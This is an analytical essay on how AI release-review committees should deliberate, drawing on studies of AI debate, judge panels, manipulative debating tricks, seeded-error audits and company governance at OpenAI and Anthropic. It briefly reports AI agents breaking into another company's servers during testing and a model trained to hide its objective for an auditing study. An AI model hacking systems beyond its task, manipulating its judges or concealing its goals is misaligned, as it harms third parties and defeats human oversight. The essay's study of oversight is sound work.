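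The AI players had an advantage because they were copies of the same model. They described the shape in similar ways from the start and changed their descriptions less than people did. People resisted descriptions they thought came from an AI, but accepted them as they came to look like the group's normal way of speaking. When Chen and colleagues told the AI players to stick to their own descriptions, the group agreed less, but the AI had more influence over the ideas in the final descriptions.

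The exact percentages shouldn't guide a committee's design. Three AI players made up the 12.5% share, so that condition had only 24 players. When the researchers used a weaker model for a third of the players, agreement was about as high as in the 12.5% condition. The game also had no correct description, so it can't show whether the AI made people more or less accurate.

Errors may spread in a committee that discusses a file with several copies of one model. If three copies all describe a cyberattack result as "reassuring", a reviewer who has doubts may take that as the majority view, even though the three opinions are worth little more than one. The chair can avoid this by letting only one copy speak, or by keeping the AI's findings out of the discussion until the human members have recorded their own.

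### Which jobs have improved decisions

The evidence for better decisions is strongest when the AI supplies all the facts together with a recommendation, although Zercher and colleagues made the task easier by giving the AI complete information and a rule for using it. The evidence for interactive criticism of another AI's advice is weaker and comes from one small, barely significant gain. Calling on quiet members brings more facts into the discussion but hasn't improved the decision. The evidence on general facilitation, counterarguments in unequal groups and guided reflection is about how people talked or felt. Relaying a junior member's objections made that member feel worse.

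The three reviewers might therefore get more from an AI that looks for connections between their notes than from one that chairs their meeting. It could point out that the length of the dangerous answers, the filter's speed and the three-second limit together let those answers through, and cite the note behind each fact. The reviewers could then check the arithmetic rather than trust a recommendation. A committee could test this on an old file by dividing the facts behind a known fault among several people's notes. It could then see whether the AI connects those facts and how many false connections it also reports.

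## Whether judges of an AI debate should confer or vote

A committee can also act as the judge in an AI debate, where two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and the judge, who may know much less than either system, decides which is right. Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed this method in 2018. Researchers hope it will let people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, on the theory that a lie is harder to defend than to expose.

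Suppose the three reviewers in the running example want to know whether the cyberattack test shows that the model is too weak to carry out a real attack. One AI argues that it does and cites the low score. The other quotes the log line showing that the tools crashed. The reviewers can check that line without searching the whole log.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer while the judge asks it questions. In most of these experiments, they assign the consultant's answer at random, so it argues for the wrong answer half the time, with no opponent to point this out.

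Most experiments have also used one judge per debate. A panel might be harder to mislead, because an argument that fools only one member in three will usually lose a vote. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested whether panels do better in practice and whether their members should talk before deciding.

### One judge at a time

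The 507 human judges were recruited online and were not experts in the ten scientific and technological developments debated, such as nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. Each person first chose between two general statements, for example that people have or have not managed to build aircraft that fly reliably faster than sound. About half started from the false belief. The judges then chose between two specific statements, in this example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which is true, or that it had funded research into such flights and given up because they weren't viable.

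After giving a first answer, most judges read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each of which made three arguments of up to 100 words. The other judges questioned a consultant instead. All the judges then answered again. The table shows the share of correct answers at each stage, counting votes by group and all other answers by person.

| Procedure | At the start | After the debate or consultancy | After discussion |
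|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy, one judge | 51.3% | 48.8% | |
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% | |
| Debate, then discussion among people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AIs | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Debate, majority vote of three | 43.1% | 62.5% | |
| Debate, confidence-weighted vote of three | 45.8% | 65.3% | |

Debate significantly improved the accuracy of people judging alone, while consultancy did not. Yet consultancy raised their average confidence more than debate did, from 57 to 73 out of 100.

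The 16-point gain from debate is probably an overestimate, because those 92 judges happened to start well below the 50% expected from guessing. Another 232 people read debates before going on to a discussion. Across all 324 people, accuracy rose about 10 points, from 48.5% to 58.6%, with 58 people switching from a wrong answer to a right one and 25 switching from right to wrong.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on a subject about which people have firm opinions. They asked 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, and both groups gained about seven points. Accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy.

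The consultants in that study, each a lone AI, were persuasive even when they were wrong. Judges switched answers in 75% of sessions where the consultant correctly opposed their wrong answer, and in 51% of sessions where it wrongly opposed their right one. This means judges could tell good arguments from bad ones to some extent.

A consultant that is wrong half the time is a weak baseline for debate, since real AI advisers are usually right. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) uses a harder comparison called open consultancy, in which the AI argues for its own answer. In the paper's preliminary experiment, GPT-3.5 answered 75% of the questions correctly on its own. People who consulted it got 69% right, and people who also read its arguments for both answers got 73%, so both groups would have done at least as well by accepting the AI's answers.

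Those arguments were a single round with no replies, so a full debate might have helped more. In the main experiment, 106 people researched an AI's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. A committee that tries debate should therefore check whether its judges are more accurate than the AI's own unopposed answer, since outperforming a consultant that argues for a random answer is much weaker evidence that debate helps.

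### Voting and talking after the debate

Carro and colleagues took people who had already judged the same debate alone, sorted them into 72 artificial groups of three, and counted their votes, rather than running a separate experiment on voting. They also tried giving more weight to the votes of more confident people. Weighted voting had the highest final accuracy of any procedure, but it beat ordinary majority voting by only two of the 72 groups, and it had the same two-group lead before the debate.

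The gain of about 19 points under either rule compares each group's vote before and after the debate, so it doesn't measure the advantage of voting over a single judge. Majority voting also exaggerates improvements in individual accuracy. If debate raises the accuracy of three independent judges from 48.5% to 58.6% each, the accuracy of their majority vote rises from 47.8% to 62.8%, so a ten-point improvement becomes a 15-point one. The observed 62.5% is close to that prediction, which suggests that voting added about four points to the accuracy of a single judge.

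Discussion barely changed how many judges answered correctly. After reading a debate and answering alone, 127 people entered chat rooms with one to three other judges and a coordinator, who encouraged everyone to take part and closed the discussion after three to ten minutes. Six corrected a wrong answer and seven abandoned a right one. In the other discussion condition, 105 people each talked to two AIs, one assigned to each side, without being told who or what they were talking to. Three more were right after the discussion than before, which could easily be chance.

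The judges in each of these discussions had all read the same six short arguments, so none of them had facts that the others lacked. The researchers had also told them not to look anything up, so they could not prove a point by finding the source. A committee whose members hold different facts, or can open the log during the meeting, might gain more from discussion.

Talking to other people raised judges' confidence from 66 to 71. Before any discussion, confidence was a useful guide to accuracy, since judges who were at least 85% sure were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for judges overall. If discussion makes everyone more confident without making them more accurate, a committee that wants to weight votes by confidence should collect the ratings before the meeting.

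All of these judges were choosing between two written statements, one of which was true, and that is much easier to organise than a search for unknown faults. Even a perfect panel of judges won't catch an error that neither debater mentions. For example, two AIs can debate whether the cyberattack test was sound only if somebody has thought to ask, or if the AI arguing against release finds the crashed runs itself.

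### When all the judges make the same mistake

Half of the artificial groups had a majority who had started from the true general belief, and the other half had a majority who had started from the false one. After the debate, the first kind voted correctly 83% of the time. Debate raised the second kind's accuracy from 19% to 42%, but most of these groups still voted for the wrong answer. Adding more judges with the same false belief would make these groups' votes even less reliable, because each added judge would be wrong more often than right.

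The UK AI Security Institute describes systematic human error as a weak point of debate. In its mathematical model, the procedure can consult the human judge repeatedly. Asking the same question enough times can overcome the judge's random errors, but it doesn't help with systematic ones, which require different questions. The institute isn't discussing panels, but the same reasoning applies to them, because consulting a second judge with the same misconception is much like asking the first one again.

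Suppose all three reviewers assume that a safety filter is fast enough if it checks a typical answer in under a second. They will all say yes to "Is the filter fast enough?", and so would a dozen colleagues who share the assumption. They are more likely to notice the problem with this assumption if someone asks how long the filter takes to check the longest dangerous answer, and what the user sees in the meantime.

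UK AISI also sketches a way to protect a debate from errors that nobody can locate in advance. The method assumes that people are wrong about no more than a small share of questions. The debater attacking a claim may overwrite the judge's answers on up to that share, and the debater defending the claim wins only if its case still holds. In theory, this rewards arguments that don't depend on any one human judgment. A committee could similarly ask whether it would still approve the model if its answer to any single question were wrong.

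It is hard to decide which questions to count when saying that people get only a small share wrong. People may be wrong about few of the questions they normally encounter, but AI systems trained to win debates could learn to steer every argument towards the unusual questions that people get wrong.

### Debaters who exploit the judges

Ordinary arguments can also exploit people's weaknesses. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge AI debates about which of two suspects was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick: repeating an early claim to influence how judges saw later evidence, arguing from a fallacy, using needless jargon or talking at greater length. The side using the trick was sometimes right about the culprit and sometimes wrong.

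On average, the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The experiment was too small to show that any one trick worked by itself. The researchers kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, and they told the debaters which tricks to use. The result therefore shows that people are susceptible, but not how often AI debaters would use such tricks unprompted.

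A majority vote can magnify an effect of this size if it shifts every judge slightly in the same direction. Suppose nine independent judges would each choose the truth 60% of the time in an honest debate, so their majority would be right 73% of the time. If a trick on the false side lowers each judge's accuracy to 51.4%, the majority's falls to about 53%, a drop of twenty points compared with nine for a single judge. Voting does protect a committee from arguments that badly fool only a few members.

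Only 30% of judges correctly identified the manipulative side, and they were less likely to vote for it than the other judges were (48% compared with 63%). Judges whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% of the others who gave explanations. This doesn't prove that directing people to the evidence would help, because more careful readers may have been better both at focusing on the evidence and at reaching the right verdict. Still, a committee loses little by requiring each judge to name the page or log entry behind a verdict.

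Speaking order may be another shared weakness. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. However, the experiment used only four stories, each with a fixed order, so the two in which the truth came first may have been easier. Carro and colleagues have firmer evidence from small AI judges, which read every debate in both orders. Gemma-3-4B chose the correct statement 68% of the time when its advocate spoke first and 27% when its advocate spoke second. A panel can guard against this by giving half its members one order and half the other. A preference for the first speaker would then divide the panel instead of moving every vote the same way.

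### Panels of AI judges

A company might want AI judges instead, because they cost less than people and can read many more debates. Carro and colleagues found that debate helped AI judges less reliably. When the models were given no belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% with debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. These models already knew most of the answers, so they had little to learn from debate.

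The researchers instructed each AI judge to start from either the true or the false general belief, to see how panels behave when some members are wrong. In one experiment, three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 read a debate, answered separately, then discussed it until they agreed. A majority vote just before the discussion would have been right in 49% of panels, while the agreed answers were right in 44%.

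Part of this loss may come from deadlock. The net loss was only 19 panels, and about 16 of the 386 panels never agreed, which the researchers counted as wrong. In a release decision, a deadlocked panel might send the question to someone else, which is much better than agreeing on a wrong answer. Even so, discussion helped little, since only five panels went from wrong to right.

When the copies could discuss without having to agree, their accuracy barely changed. Copies in the minority were about three times as likely to switch answers as those in the majority, and being right did not make them less likely to switch. In panels of three, a lone copy with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a lone copy with the wrong answer adopted the right one 17.7% of the time. That difference was not significant after correcting for the number of tests, so the evidence better supports a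 tendency to follow the majority than a preference for wrong answers.

Panels that mixed different models did better. In mixed panels of seven, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, and minorities adopted the majority's answer more often when they were wrong than when they were right. But the researchers had also given the members of mixed panels different personas, such as a religion and a political affiliation, so the better results may not be due entirely to the mix of models. They also didn't have any mixed panels vote, so the experiment doesn't show whether such a panel should confer or vote.

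Weighting AI votes by confidence could be harmful. Human judges who felt sure were more often right, but AI judges instructed to start from a false belief were more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones.

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, found no benefit from discussion on a simpler task. Small language models, given the correct answers, marked responses to maths, science and general questions as right or wrong. Panels of three then criticised one another's verdicts for up to five rounds. Every panel ended up less accurate than its strongest member working alone, and even the best-performing versions fell short by 0.7 to 3.3 points. With majority voting, the best panel beat the best single judge by only 0.06 points, because the leading models made mostly the same mistakes. The researchers suggest that a right-or-wrong verdict gives judges little to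 discuss, so a confident but wrong judge can sway a correct one without offering anything new.

AI panels gain far more when they have to find faults. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), Wang, Singh and colleagues at Amazon had panels look for faulty steps in long solutions to competition maths problems. Each AI first listed the faults it found and cited the step where each occurred. The panel then either discussed the lists, under a moderator that could read the discussion but not the solution, or passed them to one AI to check and merge.

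Three runs of the same open model, followed by discussion, scored 82.3 on a scale that balances catching faulty steps against wrongly flagging sound ones. The best single run scored about 69. Repeated runs of one model add almost nothing to a vote, but these runs evidently found different faults, and the panel could keep what each had found.

Most of the gain came from pooling the separate lists. In four of the six panels, discussion scored higher than simply keeping every reported fault, and in the other two it scored lower. Majority voting scored roughly 9 to 26 points lower than discussion in all six because, as in the example of the three reviewers, two AIs seldom flagged exactly the same step. It caught only 38% to 63% of the faulty steps, although most of the faults it reported were real.

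In a panel of five small and medium-sized models, discussion caught 77% of the faulty steps, and merging by a single AI caught 71%. However, 83% of the steps flagged after merging were faulty, compared with 78% after discussion. For the panel of three identical models, merging cost about half as much as discussion. Wang and colleagues scored only whether the AIs pointed to the right steps, so an AI could have received credit for flagging a faulty step while misunderstanding the fault. That would matter to a committee that had to decide how serious the fault was.

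### Narrowing the disagreement

In a debate, the judges must settle whatever the two AIs dispute, even when they can't assess most of it. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, propose that the AIs try to resolve the dispute themselves. Each round, they look for the crux, the premise or step that causes their disagreement. Each then either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after a set number of rounds, and a weaker judge reads the exchange and decides.

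The researchers tested this on 620 difficult exam questions, mostly at graduate level, on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. The judges were small AI models. On average, they chose the right answer 62.1% of the time after this procedure and 49.2% after a debate. They were right 57.0% of the time when the two models wrote separate reports without interacting. Debate was therefore worse than no exchange on these questions.

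The judges contributed very little to that 62.1%. The two models reached agreement on at least 96% of the questions, and one of the judges, GPT-4o-mini, accepted the agreed answer in all but two of 607 cases. More than a third of the results were wrong, nearly always because both models had settled on the wrong answer. Always accepting the answer of the stronger model in each pair would have been right 64.6% of the time, slightly more often than the whole procedure, though a committee may not know which model is stronger.

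The method also assumes that both AIs are honestly looking for the truth, and its advantage over debate disappeared when the researchers used more capable judges. They didn't test it with human judges, who might question an agreed answer more than GPT-4o-mini did.

A committee could ask the AIs to find the crux of their disagreement without letting them decide the answer. If two AIs disagree about whether dangerous answers can get past the safety filter, they might trace the dispute to whether the filter lets an answer through if it hasn't finished checking it within three seconds. The security engineer can settle that by timing one long answer. She should do so even if the AIs have come to agree, because if both had misread the filter's settings, they would sound just as certain as if they had read them correctly.

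## Whether the findings carry over to decisions to release AI systems

Most groups in these experiments worked together once, on a task that a researcher had prepared. The people who review an AI system before release usually work for the company that built it, and they will meet again to review the next one. Companies have published only some details of how these reviews work.

### Who advises and who decides

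Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, company leaders from different departments, recommends which safeguards a dangerous capability requires before release. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. OpenAI (2026) published a second framework in May to show how its practices fit Californian and European rules, but said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation.

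*Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* reports that OpenAI did not name the group's members in the framework, although a spokesperson said who led it. OpenAI also does not appear to have published rules on whether members record separate judgments before they talk, what happens to a minority view, or whether they vote.

OpenAI also changed who prepares the evidence. In July 2026, it split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks and gave biology and cybersecurity to separate senior owners, so no single team has all the evidence, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. This division can create hidden profiles like the slow safety filter in the running example. The Safety Advisory Group could still combine the facts, but only if each owner reports even those that look harmless. A few weeks after the split, OpenAI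 slowed its next model because of the model's cyber capabilities, but it has not said who made that decision.

Anthropic bases its reviews on risk reports, which set out how dangerous it thinks its models are and why. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, covers how the company prepares these reports, what it may redact and when outsiders review them. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the rules in an earlier version. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, had to approve a report if the decision to proceed rested partly on how little the model would add to existing risks. An independent third party had to review the report if the model was "highly capable" and Anthropic considered the report significantly redacted.

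In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request an outside review of any risk report and to approve the reviewers. The Trust had not requested one when The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* covered the August report. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a review by Claude of one of the report's risk assessments. This review may have caught some faults, but it is not an outside opinion, because Claude is Anthropic's own AI.

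Anthropic also appears to have published no rules on whether its reviewers judge separately, record dissent or vote. Outsiders can therefore find out who may overrule whom at both companies, but not which of the formats tested in the experiments, if any, their reviewers use.

### An outside reader disagrees

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments. In May 2026, it published a review of the argument in Anthropic's February report that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research (METR, 2026). METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". It also thought the survey was too small and too crudely worded to provide much evidence about the overall risk.

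METR still accepted the conclusion because more evidence had appeared since the release, including its own tests. With only the evidence in the report, it would probably have disagreed. The miscounted answer was the kind of fault that seeded-error studies measure, since one reader can find and prove it, but correcting it would not have made the argument adequate.

The dispute over the August report was about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic told the public that the speed-up was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. The central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. From figures in the private version, METR calculated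 that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But it found it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold meant to give early warning.

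METR could compare the two versions only because Anthropic had shared the private one. A committee that received only the public report could have checked every number in it without learning that the company's estimate was so close to two, and adding reviewers or improving the deliberation format would not have changed that.

Whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold was harder to settle. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews, without payment. METR concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but said that 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. Even a well-informed outsider could therefore measure the speed-up only roughly. The estimate also covers every cause of faster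 progress, not only AI, so it can't be compared directly with the threshold.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read her colleagues' findings and thought the threshold had already been crossed. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The filing brought Anthropic's position closer to METR's but didn't settle whether the threshold had already been met in July.

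### What outsiders may see and print

Anthropic's control over METR's evidence and text differed from one review to the next.

| METR's review | Main evidence | Anthropic's rights over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1, before release (September) | Anthropic's benchmark scores, questionnaire answers and an interview, plus a few tests by METR | Review and edit |
| August report, section on misalignment (October) | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Veto or redact |
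| August report, section on automated research (November) | The private version, other internal data and interviews | Redact non-public information |

For the September evaluation, METR (2026) had ten working days to test the model but relied mainly on information Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight. They report that Anthropic reviewed their text and redacted nothing, and that they changed no conclusions during that process.

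Redaction mattered much more in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could say where the redactions affected its conclusions but not what they covered. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, defended the redactions but acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, found that the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions, with noted exceptions.

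METR's review adds an opinion from outside the company, but the public sees little of the evidence behind it. Readers did learn that the METR team was not unanimous about the speed-up, while neither company publishes whether its own reviewers agreed.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A week later they published an open letter disputing the company's account, and OpenAI responded the next day.

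ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives both sides' accounts of the dismissals. OpenAI said that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further details. Korbak said he was told he had been fired for how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate an incident in which its AI agents broke into another company's servers. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable and, according to the letter, had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed that OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

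No published evidence settles which account is right, and whether the remaining staff feel free to object is a separate question. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, colleagues who don't know which rule the three broke may avoid anything that resembles it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), the researchers wrote that the way OpenAI had communicated about the firings had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". But the researchers were parties to the dispute, and they were describing other people's feelings after they themselves had left the company. A survey of the remaining staff, run by someone who did not report to OpenAI's leadership, would be much better evidence.

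The letter's recipients included the Safety Advisory Group and the Safety and Security Committee, the bodies that would need to hear from worried staff before a release. Outside reviewers also depend on staff. METR learned a good deal about Anthropic from interviews, and an employee who thinks a careless answer could get her fired will probably give shorter answers.

In the experiments on appointed opposition, people who dissented lost some goodwill within the group but could not lose their careers over it. People in a company therefore probably hold back more than the participants did.

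Formal channels can help staff report safety concerns. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists three, including an anonymous channel for possible violations of its scaling policy. Anthropic also publishes a policy against retaliation. But a committee member who thinks the evidence for release is weak may have no violation to report. She needs a way to record her disagreement before the decision, such as a private ballot.

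### What makes a release different

Companies make few release decisions and, unlike radiologists, rarely learn later whether they were right. If they block a model, they can't observe what its release would have caused. If they approve one, serious harm would show that something went wrong, but a year without such harm might only mean that nobody had tried to misuse the model yet. METR's second look at Opus 4.6 shows that some evidence arrives after release. That evidence came too late for the Opus 4.6 decision, but it could have improved the next one.

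Methods that depend on members' track records are hard to use for release decisions. Weighting votes by past accuracy, or choosing a quorum from known rates of misses and false alarms, requires many decisions with known answers. A committee can measure those rates for fault-finding, but it will mostly have to guess them for the release vote.

Committee members who share an employer tend to have read the same internal documents, used the same tools and heard the same arguments for the product, so their errors are likely to be more correlated than those of strangers recruited for an experiment. Many of them also own shares whose value may depend on the release. But people who have worked together may know whose judgment to trust on cyberattacks, which members of anonymous Delphi panels could not know.

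The evidence a release committee sees usually comes from people who want the model released. In hidden-profile experiments, the researchers gave every relevant fact to at least one member, so a perfect discussion could always recover the answer. A release committee has no such guarantee. If the developers never tested the model with working tools, no member can report the result. Appointed opponents and AI debaters can't supply the missing result either if they can only use the evidence already on file. They need the right to request new tests and enough time to run them before the vote.

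Some harm also happens before release. OpenAI's agents attacked the other company's servers during testing, when the public had no access to the model. Brinsa notes that a company can already be using a model internally to help build its successor while the public still sees the previous generation. A committee that meets only before public launches would miss such cases, however well it deliberated.

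Most of these differences make me trust the experiments less about the final vote than about fault-finding. A log that records crashes as failures is wrong no matter who employs the reader, and having several people search separately before they meet should still help. I am much less sure that a consensus of colleagues who have all spent a year on the product is as reliable as a consensus of students.

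### Grant panels

Research funders have a similar problem, because they never learn what the rejected projects would have achieved. But they can give the same applications to several panels, which AI companies rarely seem to do with release decisions.

Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017, *Your Comments Are Meaner Than Your Score*) recruited experienced reviewers for the US National Institutes of Health into four panels that scored the same pool of applications. After discussion, reviewers on the same panel agreed more, but the panels agreed less with one another. This was partly because each panel settled on its own standard as members discussed how to use the scale, such as whether a reviewer's criticisms justified such a good score.

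Fogelholm and colleagues (2012) got a less discouraging result in Finland (*Panel discussion does not improve reliability of peer review for medical research grant proposals*). They randomly assigned thirty reviewers to two panels, and both panels assessed the same 65 proposals. Agreement between the panels' final scores was 0.23, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Averaging the reviewers' separate scores, with no discussion, also gave 0.23, so discussion made these panels' scores neither less nor more reliable.

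Neither study could establish which panel was right, but both show that unanimity after a meeting is weak evidence that another competent panel would have agreed. A company with only one release committee can't tell whether another would reach the same decision, but it could occasionally give the same file to a second group that has no contact with the first. If one group approves and the other doesn't, the decision depended on who reviewed the file, and leadership should know that before it acts.

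### Drug advisory committees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts whether a new drug's benefits outweigh its risks. Members used to vote aloud in turn, but in 2007 and 2008 the agency moved to simultaneous voting because it was concerned that early votes might influence later ones. Members now discuss the drug, vote at the same moment, and then state their votes and reasons for the record.

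Newham and Midjord (2019), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, analysed the voting records and found evidence that members had followed earlier votes under the old procedure. This is the same behaviour as in the urn experiment, but among experts with much more at stake. The finding doesn't show that simultaneous votes are more accurate. A member who changes her vote after hearing a respected specialist may be correcting a mistake, and the discussion still gives members plenty of chances to influence each other. But voting simultaneously takes no extra effort and leaves a better record of how divided the committee was, so a release committee has little reason not to do the same.

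Drug committees differ from company committees in two other ways that may matter more than the order of voting. Their members don't work for the manufacturer, and they usually receive two briefing documents, one from the manufacturer and one from FDA staff who have examined the data themselves. The committee can learn from the FDA document about weaknesses that the manufacturer would rather not emphasise.

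The FDA can reject its advisory committees' advice, much as OpenAI's leadership can reject the Safety Advisory Group's. The committees' votes and the FDA's decisions are both public, so outsiders can count how often they differ. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) found that the FDA disagreed with its committees 22% of the time between 2008 and 2015, and that about three-quarters of those decisions were more restrictive than the advice. Nobody outside OpenAI can make the same count, or tell whether its leadership usually overrules the advisers in favour of caution or release.

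### Planting errors to count the misses

A company can measure part of its committees' performance without waiting for real failures. Someone outside the committee can plant errors in old evidence files and compare how many the committee catches under each format. That person could copy the errors from ones that reviewers found late in real files, such as the survey answer that Anthropic miscounted. The files also need correct passages that look suspicious, since a committee could otherwise score well by flagging everything.

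The number of seeded errors a trial needs depends on the size of the difference the company hopes to detect. If separate review catches 50% of seeded errors and another format catches 65%, a trial needs about 170 independent errors for each format to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level.

Errors in the same file are not independent, because a committee that is tired or working from a badly organised file will tend to miss several at once. Each error therefore carries less information. With five errors per file and a correlation of 0.2 between them, the number of errors the trial needs grows by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.8, to about 300 errors in 60 files for each format.

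| What the trial compares | Errors per file | Errors for each format | Files for each format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% with 65% | 1 | 170 | 170 |
| 50% with 65% | 5 | about 300 | about 60 |
| 50% with 65% | 10 | about 480 | about 48 |
| 40% with 78% | 5 | about 45 | about 9 |

Planting ten errors per file instead of five reduces the number of files needed by only a fifth, and a file with ten planted errors may no longer look real. The last row uses the running example's rates for one reviewer and for three pooled independent reviewers. A company could detect the gap between those rates in a few weeks. Most formats probably differ by less, so a company learns very little from a ten-file trial that finds no difference between two of them.

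If three people each spend a day on every file, reviewing sixty files under one format takes 180 person-days. But waiting for real decisions would take far too long. If a company makes ten release decisions a year and one of the ten models is unsound, it would take 170 years to see 170 unsound models under a single format, and the company would still have to know which ones they were.

Committee members in such a trial may read more carefully than usual if they know they are being tested, so it is better to mix test files with routine work and tell members only that some files contain planted errors. The person who plants the errors needs to keep a list of them and make sure that none reaches a real decision. An AI reviewer may have been trained on the original file, especially if the company has published it, and could spot the changes from memory, so old files that were never made public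 are safer.

Seeded faults also tend to be ones that are easy to plant. Changing a percentage in a table takes a minute, while inventing a plausible flaw that spans three documents may take days. A trial that seeds only altered percentages will favour separate reading. A fair test of discussion would include some hidden profiles, which are faults that members can find only by combining what each of them knows.

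Researchers can even plant the fault in the model. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a language model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could only query the model, without access to its weights or training data, failed. Four teams are too few to show how much access matters, but the method could give release votes a known right answer, which they otherwise lack. A company could prepare evidence files for several models, some made unsafe on purpose, and see which formats lead committees to approve the unsafe ones.

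### Estimating the faults nobody found

For a real file with no planted errors, a committee can use the overlap between its members' lists of faults to estimate how many faults they all missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark and release one catch, then count how many marked fish appear in a second. Eick, Loader and colleagues applied the method to software inspection in *Estimating Software Fault Content Before Coding* (1992).

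Suppose one reviewer lists twelve faults and another lists ten, all of them real, and six appear on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's faults. If she also found half of all the faults in the file, the total is about twenty (12 × 10 / 6). Together the reviewers found sixteen different faults, so about four remain undetected.

The estimate is rough because the lists are so short. An approximate 95% range for the total runs from the sixteen faults already found to about 25, so between zero and about nine faults could remain. The estimate is still more useful than the number of faults found, which doesn't indicate how many were missed.

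The calculation assumes that the reviewers find faults independently. If some faults are obvious and others obscure, both reviewers will tend to find the obvious ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate of the remaining faults too low. A shared AI adviser has the same effect, because it points both reviewers to the same passages. If the file contains twenty faults and the adviser's hints raise the overlap from six to eight without changing the length of either list, the formula gives a total of fifteen. The reviewers have found fourteen different faults, so they would expect to find only one more, although six remain.

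Giving the reviewers different things to look for causes the opposite error. If their lists of twelve and ten share only three faults, they have found nineteen of the twenty, but the formula gives a total of forty. Dividing the search may well be the better way to find faults, but a committee that does so can't use this estimate unless two people also search the same pages for the same things.

A committee that wants the estimate should calculate it from lists that members submit before seeing the AI's findings or each other's. It should also treat the result as a minimum, because reviewers at the same company probably overlook the same faults even without an AI. Overlap between the lists cannot reveal a hidden profile like the slow safety filter.
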